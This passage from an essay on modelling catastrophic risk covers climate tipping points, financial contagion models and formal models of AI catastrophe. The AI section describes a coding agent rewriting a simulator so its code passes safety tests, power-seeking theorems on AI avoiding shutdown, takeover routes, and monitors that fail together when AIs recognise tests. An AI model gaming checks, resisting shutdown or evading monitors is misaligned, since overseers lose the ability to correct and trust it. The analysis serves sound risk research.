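| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1–3°C | 2,000 years |
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1–2°C | 10 years |
| Sinking of water south of Greenland | 1.8°C | 1.1–3.8°C | 10 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2–6°C | 100 years |
| Atlantic circulation | 4°C | 1.4–8°C | 50 years |
| Widespread permafrost collapse | 4°C | 3–6°C | 50 years |
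| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3°C | 4.5–8.7°C | 20 years |

The list of tipping points has changed. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* notes that monsoons and El Niño have dropped off many versions, while concern about East Antarctica has grown. Economic modeling has not followed the list closely. Methane from the sea floor, which accounts for over half of the increase Dietz and colleagues found, was not on the original 2008 shortlist. The boreal forest was on it but still had no economic model in 2021.

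Readers can also mistake a best estimate for an exact threshold. Grist reports that Kopp and colleagues found many references, even in scientific papers, to a "1.5-degree C tipping point", although 1.5°C is a political target. The range for the Atlantic circulation spans more than six degrees, so a country can't know that it is safe at 1.4°C or that disaster is certain at 1.6°C. If Greenland's threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, each extra tenth of a degree would add about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it.

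Coral reefs react to warming fast enough for people to check the estimate of their threshold. In October 2025 an international report led by Timothy Lenton lowered that threshold to about 1.2°C of warming and concluded that the world, at about 1.4°C, had already passed it. Some reef scientists disagree and expect corals to adapt. Since 2023 more than 80% of the world's reefs have had heat severe enough to bleach them, and divers can return to see which ones recover.

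## Financial contagion: models that reported little danger before 2008

Economists who studied bank failures had models, unlike the IPCC, which declined to give a number for fast-flowing ice because it lacked an adequate one. By 2007 a growing number of central banks were simulating contagion, the spread of losses or failures from one financial institution to others, and most simulations showed little danger. One of the best warnings of the 2008 crisis came from a paper that had no such model.

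### A warning at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to mark the coming retirement of Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave them an unwelcome paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He argued that new financial markets had made people better off overall but might also have raised the small chance of "a catastrophic meltdown".

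His argument began with fund managers' pay, which grows with the size of the fund. Investors rush into funds with high returns and are slow to leave those with low ones, so managers gain more from a good year than they lose from a bad one. Rare, severe risks are the easiest for them to hide from investors.

Suppose a manager sells insurance against an event with a 4% chance of happening each year. He collects 5 a year and must pay 200 if the event happens, so he loses 3 a year on average. But he has a 66% chance of going ten years without a claim and looking brilliant throughout. Rajan gave a real case that looked similar. Hedge funds that followed one bond-trading strategy lost 2.6% in their worst month between 1990 and 1997. After Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, they lost more than 6% in each of two consecutive months.

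Managers also copy one another, because they are rarely fired for losing money when everyone else does. Prices then drift away from what assets are worth, and many funds hold the same risks. Banks had little reason to resist this because they could sell most of the loans they made. They supplied whatever investors wanted, including risky "interest-only" mortgages, and often kept the most volatile part themselves. If those loans went bad and nobody knew which banks had the losses, "the inter-bank market could freeze up", meaning that banks might stop lending to one another.

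Rajan had evidence for several of these steps but no model that joined them. He gave no probability of a meltdown, and admitted that without one he couldn't do a precise cost-benefit analysis. He wrote that more study was needed but might take a long time, so governments should look for cheap precautions in the meantime, such as making managers keep some of their own wealth in the funds they ran.

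### What the critics wanted to see

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the formal reply (Kohn 2005, *Jackson Hole Conference*). He argued that some investors could be taking more risk without the whole system being in more danger, if the risk had moved to people who could bear it. Output and inflation had been steadier for twenty years. Between 2001 and 2003, share prices had fallen sharply and defaults had risen, yet lenders had kept lending.

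Kohn also wanted a convincing reason why investors and employers would not restrain reckless managers themselves. What he called the Greenspan doctrine placed the burden of proof on Rajan, because it held that governments should adopt regulation only if it is "clearly superior to private regulation."

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, spoke from the floor and called the paper's premise "largely misguided". He compared finance to transport, where air travel has made the worst accidents much bigger than in the days of horses, but travellers are far safer. He feared that talk like Rajan's would encourage bad regulation.

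Summers's comparison works only if financial accidents are as independent of each other as plane crashes. A thousand planes that each have a one in a thousand chance of crashing will almost never all crash on the same day. But if a thousand funds hold the same asset, and it has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing, there is a one in a thousand chance that they all collapse together. Rajan argued that pay and competition were making funds more alike, which Summers's comparison did not address.

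The two critics wanted signs of growing danger in the record, not equations. But the record would probably have looked calm even if Rajan was right. If the chance of a meltdown were 2% a year, there would be a 67% chance of twenty years without one. Rajan asked his critics to consider whether past shocks had been "large enough and in the right places" to test the system. He wrote that a fall in share prices might do less harm than losses on loans.

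In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2020), Rajan recalled that during the coffee break after the talk, two people from private firms told two powerful central bankers, "You guys have to stop us." The central bankers replied that the firms could take care of it. Rajan thought the others had seen what he had seen but were more confident that somebody would deal with it.

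### Who owes whom

Economists had meanwhile been modelling a narrower danger, that one bank's failure would bring down the banks that had lent to it. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) describes four regions whose banks keep deposits with one another. If one region's customers withdraw more than usual, its banks can draw on their deposits in the other regions, as long as the system as a whole has enough cash. If it doesn't, the banks all try to withdraw from one another, their claims cancel out, and some banks have to cash in long-term investments early at a loss.

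Whether a bank's failure spreads depends on the pattern of lending between banks. Suppose each bank can lose 5 before it fails, and bank A collapses and costs its lenders 12. If A borrowed equally from B, C and D, each loses 4 and survives. If A borrowed only from B, B from C, and C from D, then B loses 12 and fails. B's capital absorbs 5 of the loss and the other 7 falls on C, which also fails and passes a loss of 2 to D, which survives. This arithmetic leaves out the cost of cashing in investments early, which makes the losses in the chain worse. Allen and Gale called the first pattern complete and showed that it can withstand a shock that spreads through an incomplete one.

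Having many links helps less when the loss is large. If A's collapse costs 18 in the complete pattern, B, C and D each lose 6 and all fail. If A had dealt only with B, and C only with D, the damage would have stopped at B. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) similarly found that complete networks withstand small shocks better, but that large shocks are more likely to bring down every institution when the network is connected.

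Allen and Gale stated what they had left out. They excluded panic caused by incomplete information, and wrote that they were not describing any particular crisis. They also gave investments a fixed scrap value, so a bank that sold early did not lower the price for anyone else. They wrote that adding a market for the assets would complicate the analysis without changing its main features.

In 2001 Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a rule for working out the payments in a network of any shape. Each bank pays the lesser of what it owes and what it has:

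payment = min(debts, outside assets + payments received)

If a bank can't pay in full, its creditors share its assets in proportion to what it owes them. Suppose A owes B 10 and B owes C 10. A has outside assets of 4 and B has 3. A pays 4, so B loses 6. B then has 3 + 4 = 7 and pays all of it to C. C loses only 3 because B's capital absorbed the other 3.

Real banks often owe one another in circles, so nobody can work out the payments by starting at one end. A computer can start with every bank paying in full, find the banks that can't, lower their payments, and repeat until nothing changes. Eisenberg and Noe proved that under certain conditions there is only one answer. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022) later proved that those conditions are unnecessary as long as at least one firm in the network has some cash.

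### When everyone sells the same bonds

Now suppose the outside assets are all the same kind of bond, worth 1 each. A has 4 bonds, B has 3 and C has 10. C also owes its depositors 15, so, counting its loan to B, it starts with capital of 5. Losing 3 on the loan would reduce C's capital to 2 but leave it solvent.

A and B have to sell their seven bonds to pay what they can. If there are few buyers, the price might fall to 0.7. A and B then raise less money, and C's own bonds lose value. C's losses now exceed its capital, so it has to sell too, and the price falls again, say to 0.5.

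| | Price stays at 1 | Price falls to 0.7 | Price falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays B | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| B pays C | 7 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| C loses on its loan to B | 3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| C loses on its own bonds | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| C's total loss | 3 | 8.1 | 11.5 |

When the price stays at 1, the payment rule only divides A's shortfall of 6 between B and C. When the price falls to 0.5, the 17 bonds also lose 8.5 in value. Economists call this a fire sale. Whoever buys the bonds may profit later, but C will have failed by then.

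The result depends on how far the price falls. If buyers had paid 0.95 for each of the first seven bonds, C would have lost only 3.85 and survived. A modeller can look up what A owes B but has to guess what buyers will pay for a bond during a panic.

### Simulations of real banks

Central banks applied these methods to their own countries. Researchers started with the actual loans between banks, assumed that one bank had failed, and counted how many others would fail as a result. They had reason to check, because loans to other banks made up 29% of Swiss banks' assets in mid-2005 and 25% of German banks' assets.

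Christian Upper, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, surveyed the results in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (2007). He concluded that contagion through these loans was likely to be rare but could destroy a sizable part of a banking system. One study of Germany found that a single failure could bring down up to 15% of the system. The survey is dated 22 August 2007. Banks had already begun to hoard cash, and thirteen days earlier the French bank BNP Paribas had frozen three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities.

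The survey also contained good reasons not to rely on its main finding. The simulated banks hardly reacted to events. They did not call in loans in response to bad news, and their depositors did not run. Many regulators knew only each bank's total lending, so researchers often assumed that the bank had spread its loans as evenly as possible. That assumption makes the data look more like Allen and Gale's complete pattern, which best withstands small shocks.

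*Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper 2011), a revised version published after the crisis, reached the same conclusion. It lists 13 possible channels of contagion, but the studies it covers concentrate on one, losses on loans between banks. Most of the others are harder to measure, so this looks like the neglect of "soft" questions that George Akerlof complained about. The studies generally assumed that a failing bank could sell its other assets at the value in its accounts, which rules out fire sales and so understated the danger. Other assumptions, such as ignoring government guarantees, exaggerated it.

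Economists knew about fire sales before 2008. In 2005, Rodrigo Cifuentes, Gianluigi Ferrucci and Hyun Song Shin published a model that added falling prices to the Eisenberg and Noe rule. The model showed how the danger could arise but did not estimate its size for actual banks.

The historical record was also inconclusive. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although a German bank's collapse in 1974 came close to causing such failures. This could mean that the danger is small, or that governments kept stepping in before anyone could see whether failures would spread. In one earlier study, governments had rescued almost three quarters of the 104 failing banks.

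Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young showed in 2015 why simulations of this kind tend to find so little contagion. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, capital of 5 and no loans to other banks. It owes 95, a fifth of it to other banks. If its assets fall by 15, it can't repay 10 of its debt, and other banks bear a fifth of that loss, or 2. Even if its assets become worthless, other banks lose only 19, so those losses can't bankrupt a whole group of banks with combined capital above 19. Links between banks alone matter most when the first bank to fail is large, has little capital and borrows heavily from other banks, and when its lenders are small. Otherwise, a shock that hits many banks directly is more likely to cause widespread failure. Glasserman and Young added that bankruptcy costs and a loss of confidence can make the damage much larger.

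### What spread the losses in 2007 and 2008

American house prices and the value of securities made from risky mortgages fell. Many of the firms that held these securities had bought them with money borrowed overnight or for a few weeks. Kohn's evidence from 2001 to 2003, by contrast, came mainly from a fall in share prices. As Rajan explained in the interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability, a pension fund whose shares fall by a quarter doesn't have to pay its pensioners the next morning, but a firm with short-term debt has to renew it constantly. If lenders refuse, the firm defaults, and its own lenders may default in turn. This is a bank run, mostly by other institutions.

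Lenders can force a fire sale by financing a smaller share of each bond's price. Suppose a firm has 4 of its own money and lenders will finance 96% of any bond it buys, so it can hold bonds worth 100. If nervous lenders will finance only 92%, the same 4 supports bonds worth 50, and the firm has to sell half its bonds even though it hasn't lost anything yet. The sale lowers prices, which makes lenders more nervous.

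The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that people treated as being as safe as cash, had put about 1.2% of its assets into Lehman's debt. The loss on that debt was enough to push the fund's share value below a dollar. Its investors rushed to withdraw, and so did investors in other funds that had lost little or nothing. Insurance contracts on Lehman's debt led to net payments of only about $5 billion, though many people had feared they would cause huge losses.

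Direct links between institutions might still have done great damage if governments had not intervened. The insurer AIG had sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities, the kind of disaster insurance that Rajan had described in 2005. It could not meet its obligations, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion the day after Lehman failed. As Upper notes, governments rescued almost every other important institution that was about to fail. The crisis therefore did not test the simulations' finding about loans between banks, but it did show that regulators could not treat that finding as evidence that the system was safe. As with the collider studies, the calculated risk mattered less than the chance that the model was missing something important.

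Rajan was right about hidden risks and about banks that would stop trusting one another, but he expected banks to be hurt by the riskiest slices of the loans they sold. Several of the largest instead lost heavily on slices that rating agencies had called extremely safe. His explanation based on pay is also open to doubt. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to their shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, and some evidence that they did worse. Pay may still have encouraged the traders and fund managers whom Rajan mainly had in mind to take too much risk, and shareholders may themselves want more risk than is good for everyone else. But the finding makes his proposed precaution look less effective.

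A rule on managers' pay might have been worth trying anyway. Suppose a crisis costs 10% of a year's output and the rule costs 0.05% of output a year. If the rule halves the chance of a crisis, it is worthwhile when that chance would otherwise be above 1% a year. If it cuts the chance by only a twentieth, the threshold rises to 10%. Kohn's objection that such rules are easy to evade was stronger than the objection that the previous twenty years had been calm.

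### The Queen's question

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a meeting of experts and sent her a letter the following July. In it, the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy wrote that many people had foreseen trouble but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and severity. They mainly blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

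According to the letter, each risk calculation usually covered one slice of financial activity, and hardly anyone was responsible for adding the slices together. The letter contained no complaint about a shortage of mathematics, and one major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. Ten other economists then wrote to the Queen to say that the letter had criticised their profession too little. They thought universities had trained economists in mathematical technique at the expense of history, psychology and judgement about how institutions work.

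The Yale Program on Financial Stability interview suggests that a lack of imagination was only part of the problem. In late 2006 or early 2007, Rajan asked a room of risk managers whether they were worried, and nobody answered. One of them told him afterwards that those who had worried were no longer there, because "they were fired". If such firings were common, a better model would not have helped much, since an employee who presented it might also have been fired.

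### Better models after the crisis

Many researchers concluded that economists needed models of the whole system. Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia, who had studied contagion together at the Bank of England, published one in 2010. Their model has 1,000 banks with random links. Each bank has capital equal to 4% of its assets and lends 20% of its assets to other banks. If a bank spreads those loans equally over *j* borrowers and one of them fails without repaying anything, the bank loses 20%/*j* of its assets. If *j* is less than 5, that loss is more than its capital, so the bank fails too.

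Contagion spreads only if enough of these vulnerable banks are linked to one another. When the average bank had about eight links, contagion broke out in at most five of every 1,000 simulations, but when it did, every bank failed. The survey *Systemic Risk, Contagion* calls such networks "robust-yet-fragile". Such a network could survive many shocks and then collapse after another that looked no worse. This is a formal reason to discount the calm that Kohn and Summers relied on. Gai and Kapadia also included falling asset prices, which made contagion more likely.

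Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May drew on models of this type in 2011. They compared banks to species in an ecosystem and argued that regulators should worry less about each bank by itself. They wanted the largest and best-connected banks to hold extra capital, much as health officials concentrate on people who could infect many others. They also wanted banks to differ more from one another, because when every bank diversifies in the same way, each looks safer but they may all fail together.

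The physicist Neil Johnson replied that basing policy on an analogy is risky. Banks can foresee a rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, which fish can't do. This objection applies to any precise setting taken from these models. It has less force against the general advice to hold more capital, because capital absorbs losses whichever channel they come through.

In spring 2009, before the theory had matured, the Federal Reserve tested how 19 large American banks would cope with a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. In the interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability, Rajan said he thought these stress tests, together with government money for banks that needed it, were what worked, though he acknowledged that others could disagree. The tests gave investors a published estimate of each bank's losses when people feared the worst about all of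 them, and they could do this without predicting a recession.

Later tests added some of the missing channels by assumption. The Federal Reserve tells the banks with the largest trading businesses to assume that the trading partner whose failure would cost them most has defaulted, rather than trying to predict which firm will fail next. Tests can still leave out the danger that arrives. In 2022 the Federal Reserve's severe scenario had interest rates falling to almost zero. Rates rose instead, and Silicon Valley Bank lost a great deal on its bonds. In March 2023 its depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed. It was not yet subject to the tests, but a test with falling rates would not have exposed the problem.

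In September 2022, British government bond prices fell, and pension funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to those bonds had to find cash quickly. They sold bonds in a fire sale, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying about £19 billion of bonds.

The Bank then tried a different kind of test, in an exercise that ended in 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms what each would do in a ten-day market shock. It added up the answers, worked out their effect on markets, and went back to the firms for a second round. Like a Delphi survey, this method uses people's judgement where nobody has a reliable equation. The exercise showed that some firms were counting on loans that their banks did not intend to give them. A model that assumed the loans would arrive could not have found this. The method's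 weakness is that the firms were calm when they described how they would behave in an emergency. The Bank used the exercise to find weak points and did not estimate the probability of the scenario.

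## Formal models of AI catastrophe and what each one shows

In May 2023, Cowen complained on EconTalk that nobody had modelled how AI would end the world. In October he wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims", referring to one by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes. Computer scientists had already modelled other parts of the argument, and more models have followed. Each covers only one or two of the steps from today's AI companies to human extinction.

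### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines make consumption goods and more machines. Software controls how each machine divides its output, and copies itself onto every machine it builds. Machines wear out after one use, so the economy needs one new machine for each old one. People still control the electricity, which is in fixed supply.

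Suppose a machine makes three units of output. Efficient software builds one replacement and leaves two units for people. Then a copying error produces software that builds 1.1 machines and leaves 1.9. If buyers can't tell the two kinds apart, they give both the same electricity, and the faulty kind grows 117-fold in 50 generations. Hendrycks had already described this kind of selection in words.

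If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can contain the error. The price of the faulty machines drops to zero, so their owners can't sell the extra copies. The owners then stop supplying the electricity to make them.

The main result concerns buyers who can see almost everything. They observe how many machines a machine has built, plus or minus a random error. Say the error is never more than 0.1. An efficient machine then never gives a reading above 1.1, so any higher reading exposes a faulty one. If a faulty machine builds 1 + *d* machines, and buyers scrap all its copies when they catch it, its numbers multiply each generation by

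(1 + *d*) × (1 − chance of being caught)

Suppose also that the frequency of errors falls in a straight line as they get larger, reaching zero at the limit. Buyers then have a 12.5% chance of catching a machine that builds 5% too many copies, so it dies out. They have only a 0.5% chance of catching one that builds 1% too many, so it spreads by about 0.5% a generation. More accurate readings only reduce the excess a machine can build and still spread. Ely and Szentes proved that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome is that machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

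The proof depends on errors becoming less likely as they get larger, with the likelihood falling all the way to zero. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1% machine 5% of the time, and the number of these machines would shrink by 4% a generation. The model also assumes that buyers pay the same for every reading an efficient machine could give. Real buyers who had heard of faulty machines would pay less for a reading of 1.09 than for one of 1.00, or would test the machine again. Finally, the proof compares the economy's possible resting points without tracing the path between them. In the bad one, people give away their electricity and get nothing back, but they would probably have cut off the supply long before that.

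Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested three changes to the draft he had read. Costs could rise as machines multiply, which would slow their growth. Faulty machines could displace other machines instead of taking from people. And people could offer the machines contracts. As he understood the draft, people could only destroy a faulty machine once they had detected it. Contracts would be hard to add because the model represents software only by the number of copies it makes before it makes anything else. Software in the model has no preferences that a contract could satisfy, so a modeller would first need a theory of what AIs want.

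### A goal with something left out

An AI can also do harm by pursuing the goal its designers gave it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) assumes that people care about several features of the world but the AI's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the AI can increase one feature only by reducing another.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers tell the AI to raise only the first two. The total rises at first, to 20 if all four scores reach 5. But the AI continues until the first two are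 about 7.1 and the others are zero, which brings the total down to 14.1, lower than at the start.

This loss is small because I assumed that no score can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a neglected feature can fall far enough, an AI that fully optimises a fixed, incomplete goal will eventually push people's welfare below any given level. Their main condition is, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The catastrophe therefore depends on a feature that can fall very far, an AI able to push it there, and a goal that nobody corrects in the meantime.

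In the same paper, they examined what happens without some of these assumptions. If the AI leaves the features its goal doesn't mention alone, progress on that goal makes people better off. If people can keep revising the goal to name whatever matters most at the time, and the AI changes the world slowly and wastes nothing, each step also leaves them better off. These are the "outs" that Cowen hoped a model would reveal. The second works only if the AI lets people revise its goal.

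In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much designers would have to tell an AI to make a fixed goal safe. They studied goals that reward outcomes, however the AI brings them about. In one example, a power company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent couldn't do either. The designers can forbid any trick they have thought of, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

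In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designers must supply at least

*D* / *a*

bits of information. Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and *D* is roughly the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by *a* allows for all the fallback options the agent needs when its first choice is out of reach.

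Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, *a* is one in a million, and the designers want a safe result 99% of the time. Then *D* is 6.5 bits and the total is 6.5 million bits, less than a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest the total could be millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. *D* would be that large only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

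Safe outcomes might be that rare if the list includes every way of scrambling the world. But most of the unsafe outcomes would then have something obvious in common, while the theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their second theorem groups similar outcomes together but still treats the groups as unrelated. A person who learns that poisoning a reservoir is bad doesn't need a separate lesson about rivers, and an AI trained on human writing may not either, though it would take experiments to find out how far such a system generalises.

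They also proved that a modest amount of optimisation can do better than none, even with a flawed goal. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a system close to its earlier behaviour or stopping training early, though this also limits how useful the system can be.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bears on whether an AI would let people revise its goal or switch it off. It studies agents that always choose the best possible actions for their goal. For example, a robot might either be switched off or stay on and settle into one of three other final states. If we assign four different rewards to these four states in every possible order, the highest reward lands on "off" in a quarter of the orderings, and the robot does best by avoiding the switch in the rest. With a thousand final states, including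 "off", it does best by avoiding the switch in 999 out of 1,000 orderings.

The original theorems guaranteed only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this minimum to three quarters in a small example like the robot's. It also extended the argument to many agents that don't choose perfectly, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

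The shuffling counts every goal equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, and they also acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and wrote that they did not yet understand when seeking it would take power away from others. A robot that avoids being turned off keeps more options open, but doing so doesn't necessarily harm anybody.

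The philosopher David Thorstad makes this gap his main objection. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argued that the leading theorems face five challenges.

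Thorstad also doubts that mistakes in training will give AIs goals extreme enough to support the third claim. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it answered no. This is weak evidence, because a system's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it does when it has a task and the tools to carry it out. Thorstad himself notes that a system with the goal of disempowering people would have a reason to hide it.

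In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow supposed that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices become more likely as a result. He found that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency to survive or acquire resources. For example, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to take over the world first. Gallow concluded that these tendencies support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. His method has the same weakness as the shuffling, because training doesn't select desires at random and might make a desire for power much more or much less common than chance would.

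In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not help much with prediction.

A modeller can easily produce a catastrophe by leaving out the downsides of violence. If one trader in a textbook market can kill everyone else and take their goods without risk or loss, that trader can never do better by trading. But if trading would give it goods worth 10, a successful attack 12 and a failed attack nothing, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 83%. If the victims would have gone on producing goods to trade, the required chance is higher still. The result depends on the balance of power, which a modeller has to estimate from real-world evidence.

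### Multiplying six judgements

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) covers the whole route to catastrophe, but with judgements instead of theorems. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps held.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
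| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

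Carlsmith called the figures unstable and subjective, and a year later he raised his total to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. People find this difficult when several steps have a common cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the third, fourth and fifth steps have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If it is easy, they have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, as in the table. But all three steps happen 44% of the time in the hard case and 0.4% of the time in the easy one, or about 22% on average. Multiplying the averages gives only 10%. With the correct 22%, the chance of catastrophe is 11% instead of 5%.

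Someone who had allowed for the common cause would have written 40%, 84% and 66% for those steps. Carlsmith may have allowed for it already, in which case his 5% needs no correction. He warned that people tend to underestimate such connections, and that they may hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the answer. Both habits tend to make the product too low.

Carlsmith's product of probabilities also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, an AI that gained control quietly and legally might never do a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thought such routes might add a percentage point or two. If they added an independent 3%, the total would be about 8%. He did not count catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to do terrible things.

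In 2022, Alex Bates calculated 1.6% from a similar chain of steps, using a spread of estimates for each step instead of a single number. A low figure can come partly from the choice of average. Suppose half the experts imply a risk of 10% and the other half 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is 1%. If each half is equally likely to be right, someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution should use the 5%. The geometric mean is closer to what a typical expert believes, but it gives high estimates less weight.

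These calculations make disagreements easier to locate, because a critic can change one number and see how much the result shifts. But the result is no more reliable than the judgements used to produce it, and people still dispute whether a probability of this kind means anything.

### How much risk is worth taking

Unlike Carlsmith, the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the risk as given and asks how much of it society should accept in return for growth. In a simple model from 2023, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time.

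Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of current consumption. Society should continue as long as

*v* < *g* / δ

which here means until *v* reaches 10. Jones starts *v* at 6, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises matters enormously. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, society should continue for 40 years. Incomes would be 55 times as high, and there would be a one in three chance that everyone had died. If extra money loses its value faster (technically, if risk aversion is 2 instead of 1), society should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

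In 2025 Jones asked how much to spend on making AI safer. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of output a year if the money removed the whole risk, and less if it removed only part.

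The calculations help determine the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. They provide no evidence about whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion, so they give someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction no reason to change their mind.

### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

Engineers have long estimated a plant's risk of accidents that have never happened there. In a fault tree, they start with the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start with one failure and follow what happens as each safeguard works or doesn't. With both methods, they calculate a probability from estimates for the individual events.

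A fault tree for human extinction requires a list of the ways it could happen. In 2025 Andrew Critch, a co-author of Turner's paper, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman published a classification, with examples, of scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. They presented these as possibilities that people can work together to avoid. A classification like this makes it harder to overlook a route, as Carlsmith's six steps do, but it can't establish how likely any route is.

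Quantitative modelling has gone furthest with cybercrime. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators published nine models of how AI might help attackers. They divided each attack into steps and estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how often the attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose 20 gangs each attack five times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do £3 million of damage per success. The expected loss is £6 million a year. If AI raises the attacks per gang to eight and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to £14.4 million.

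To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts in a Delphi survey what a given score on a hacking test would mean for each of these numbers. They also used language models as simulated experts. They then ran many simulations with different values to find the range of possible losses. They wrote that their estimates are significantly uncertain, but argued that publishing them lets other experts see exactly where they disagree.

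This kind of modelling still has several unsolved problems. A test score may be a poor guide to what criminals can achieve against a real company, whose defenders react and may have AI of their own. Language models that serve as experts may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence. The risk models also leave out attacks that nobody has thought of.

Loss of control is harder to model than cybercrime because there are no past AI takeovers to start from, whereas modellers of cybercrime can start from the damage that criminals did before AI. Safeguards may also fail together. If two independent safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a flaw that defeats both, perhaps because one AI monitors another that learned from the same data, the total is about fifty times higher. Testing for a shared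 flaw is much harder with two AI systems than with two pumps, because the AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### How far the demand is met

People who warn about AI takeover now satisfy the weakest version of the demand for a formal model, because a critic can go through the six steps of Carlsmith's argument and say which one she rejects.

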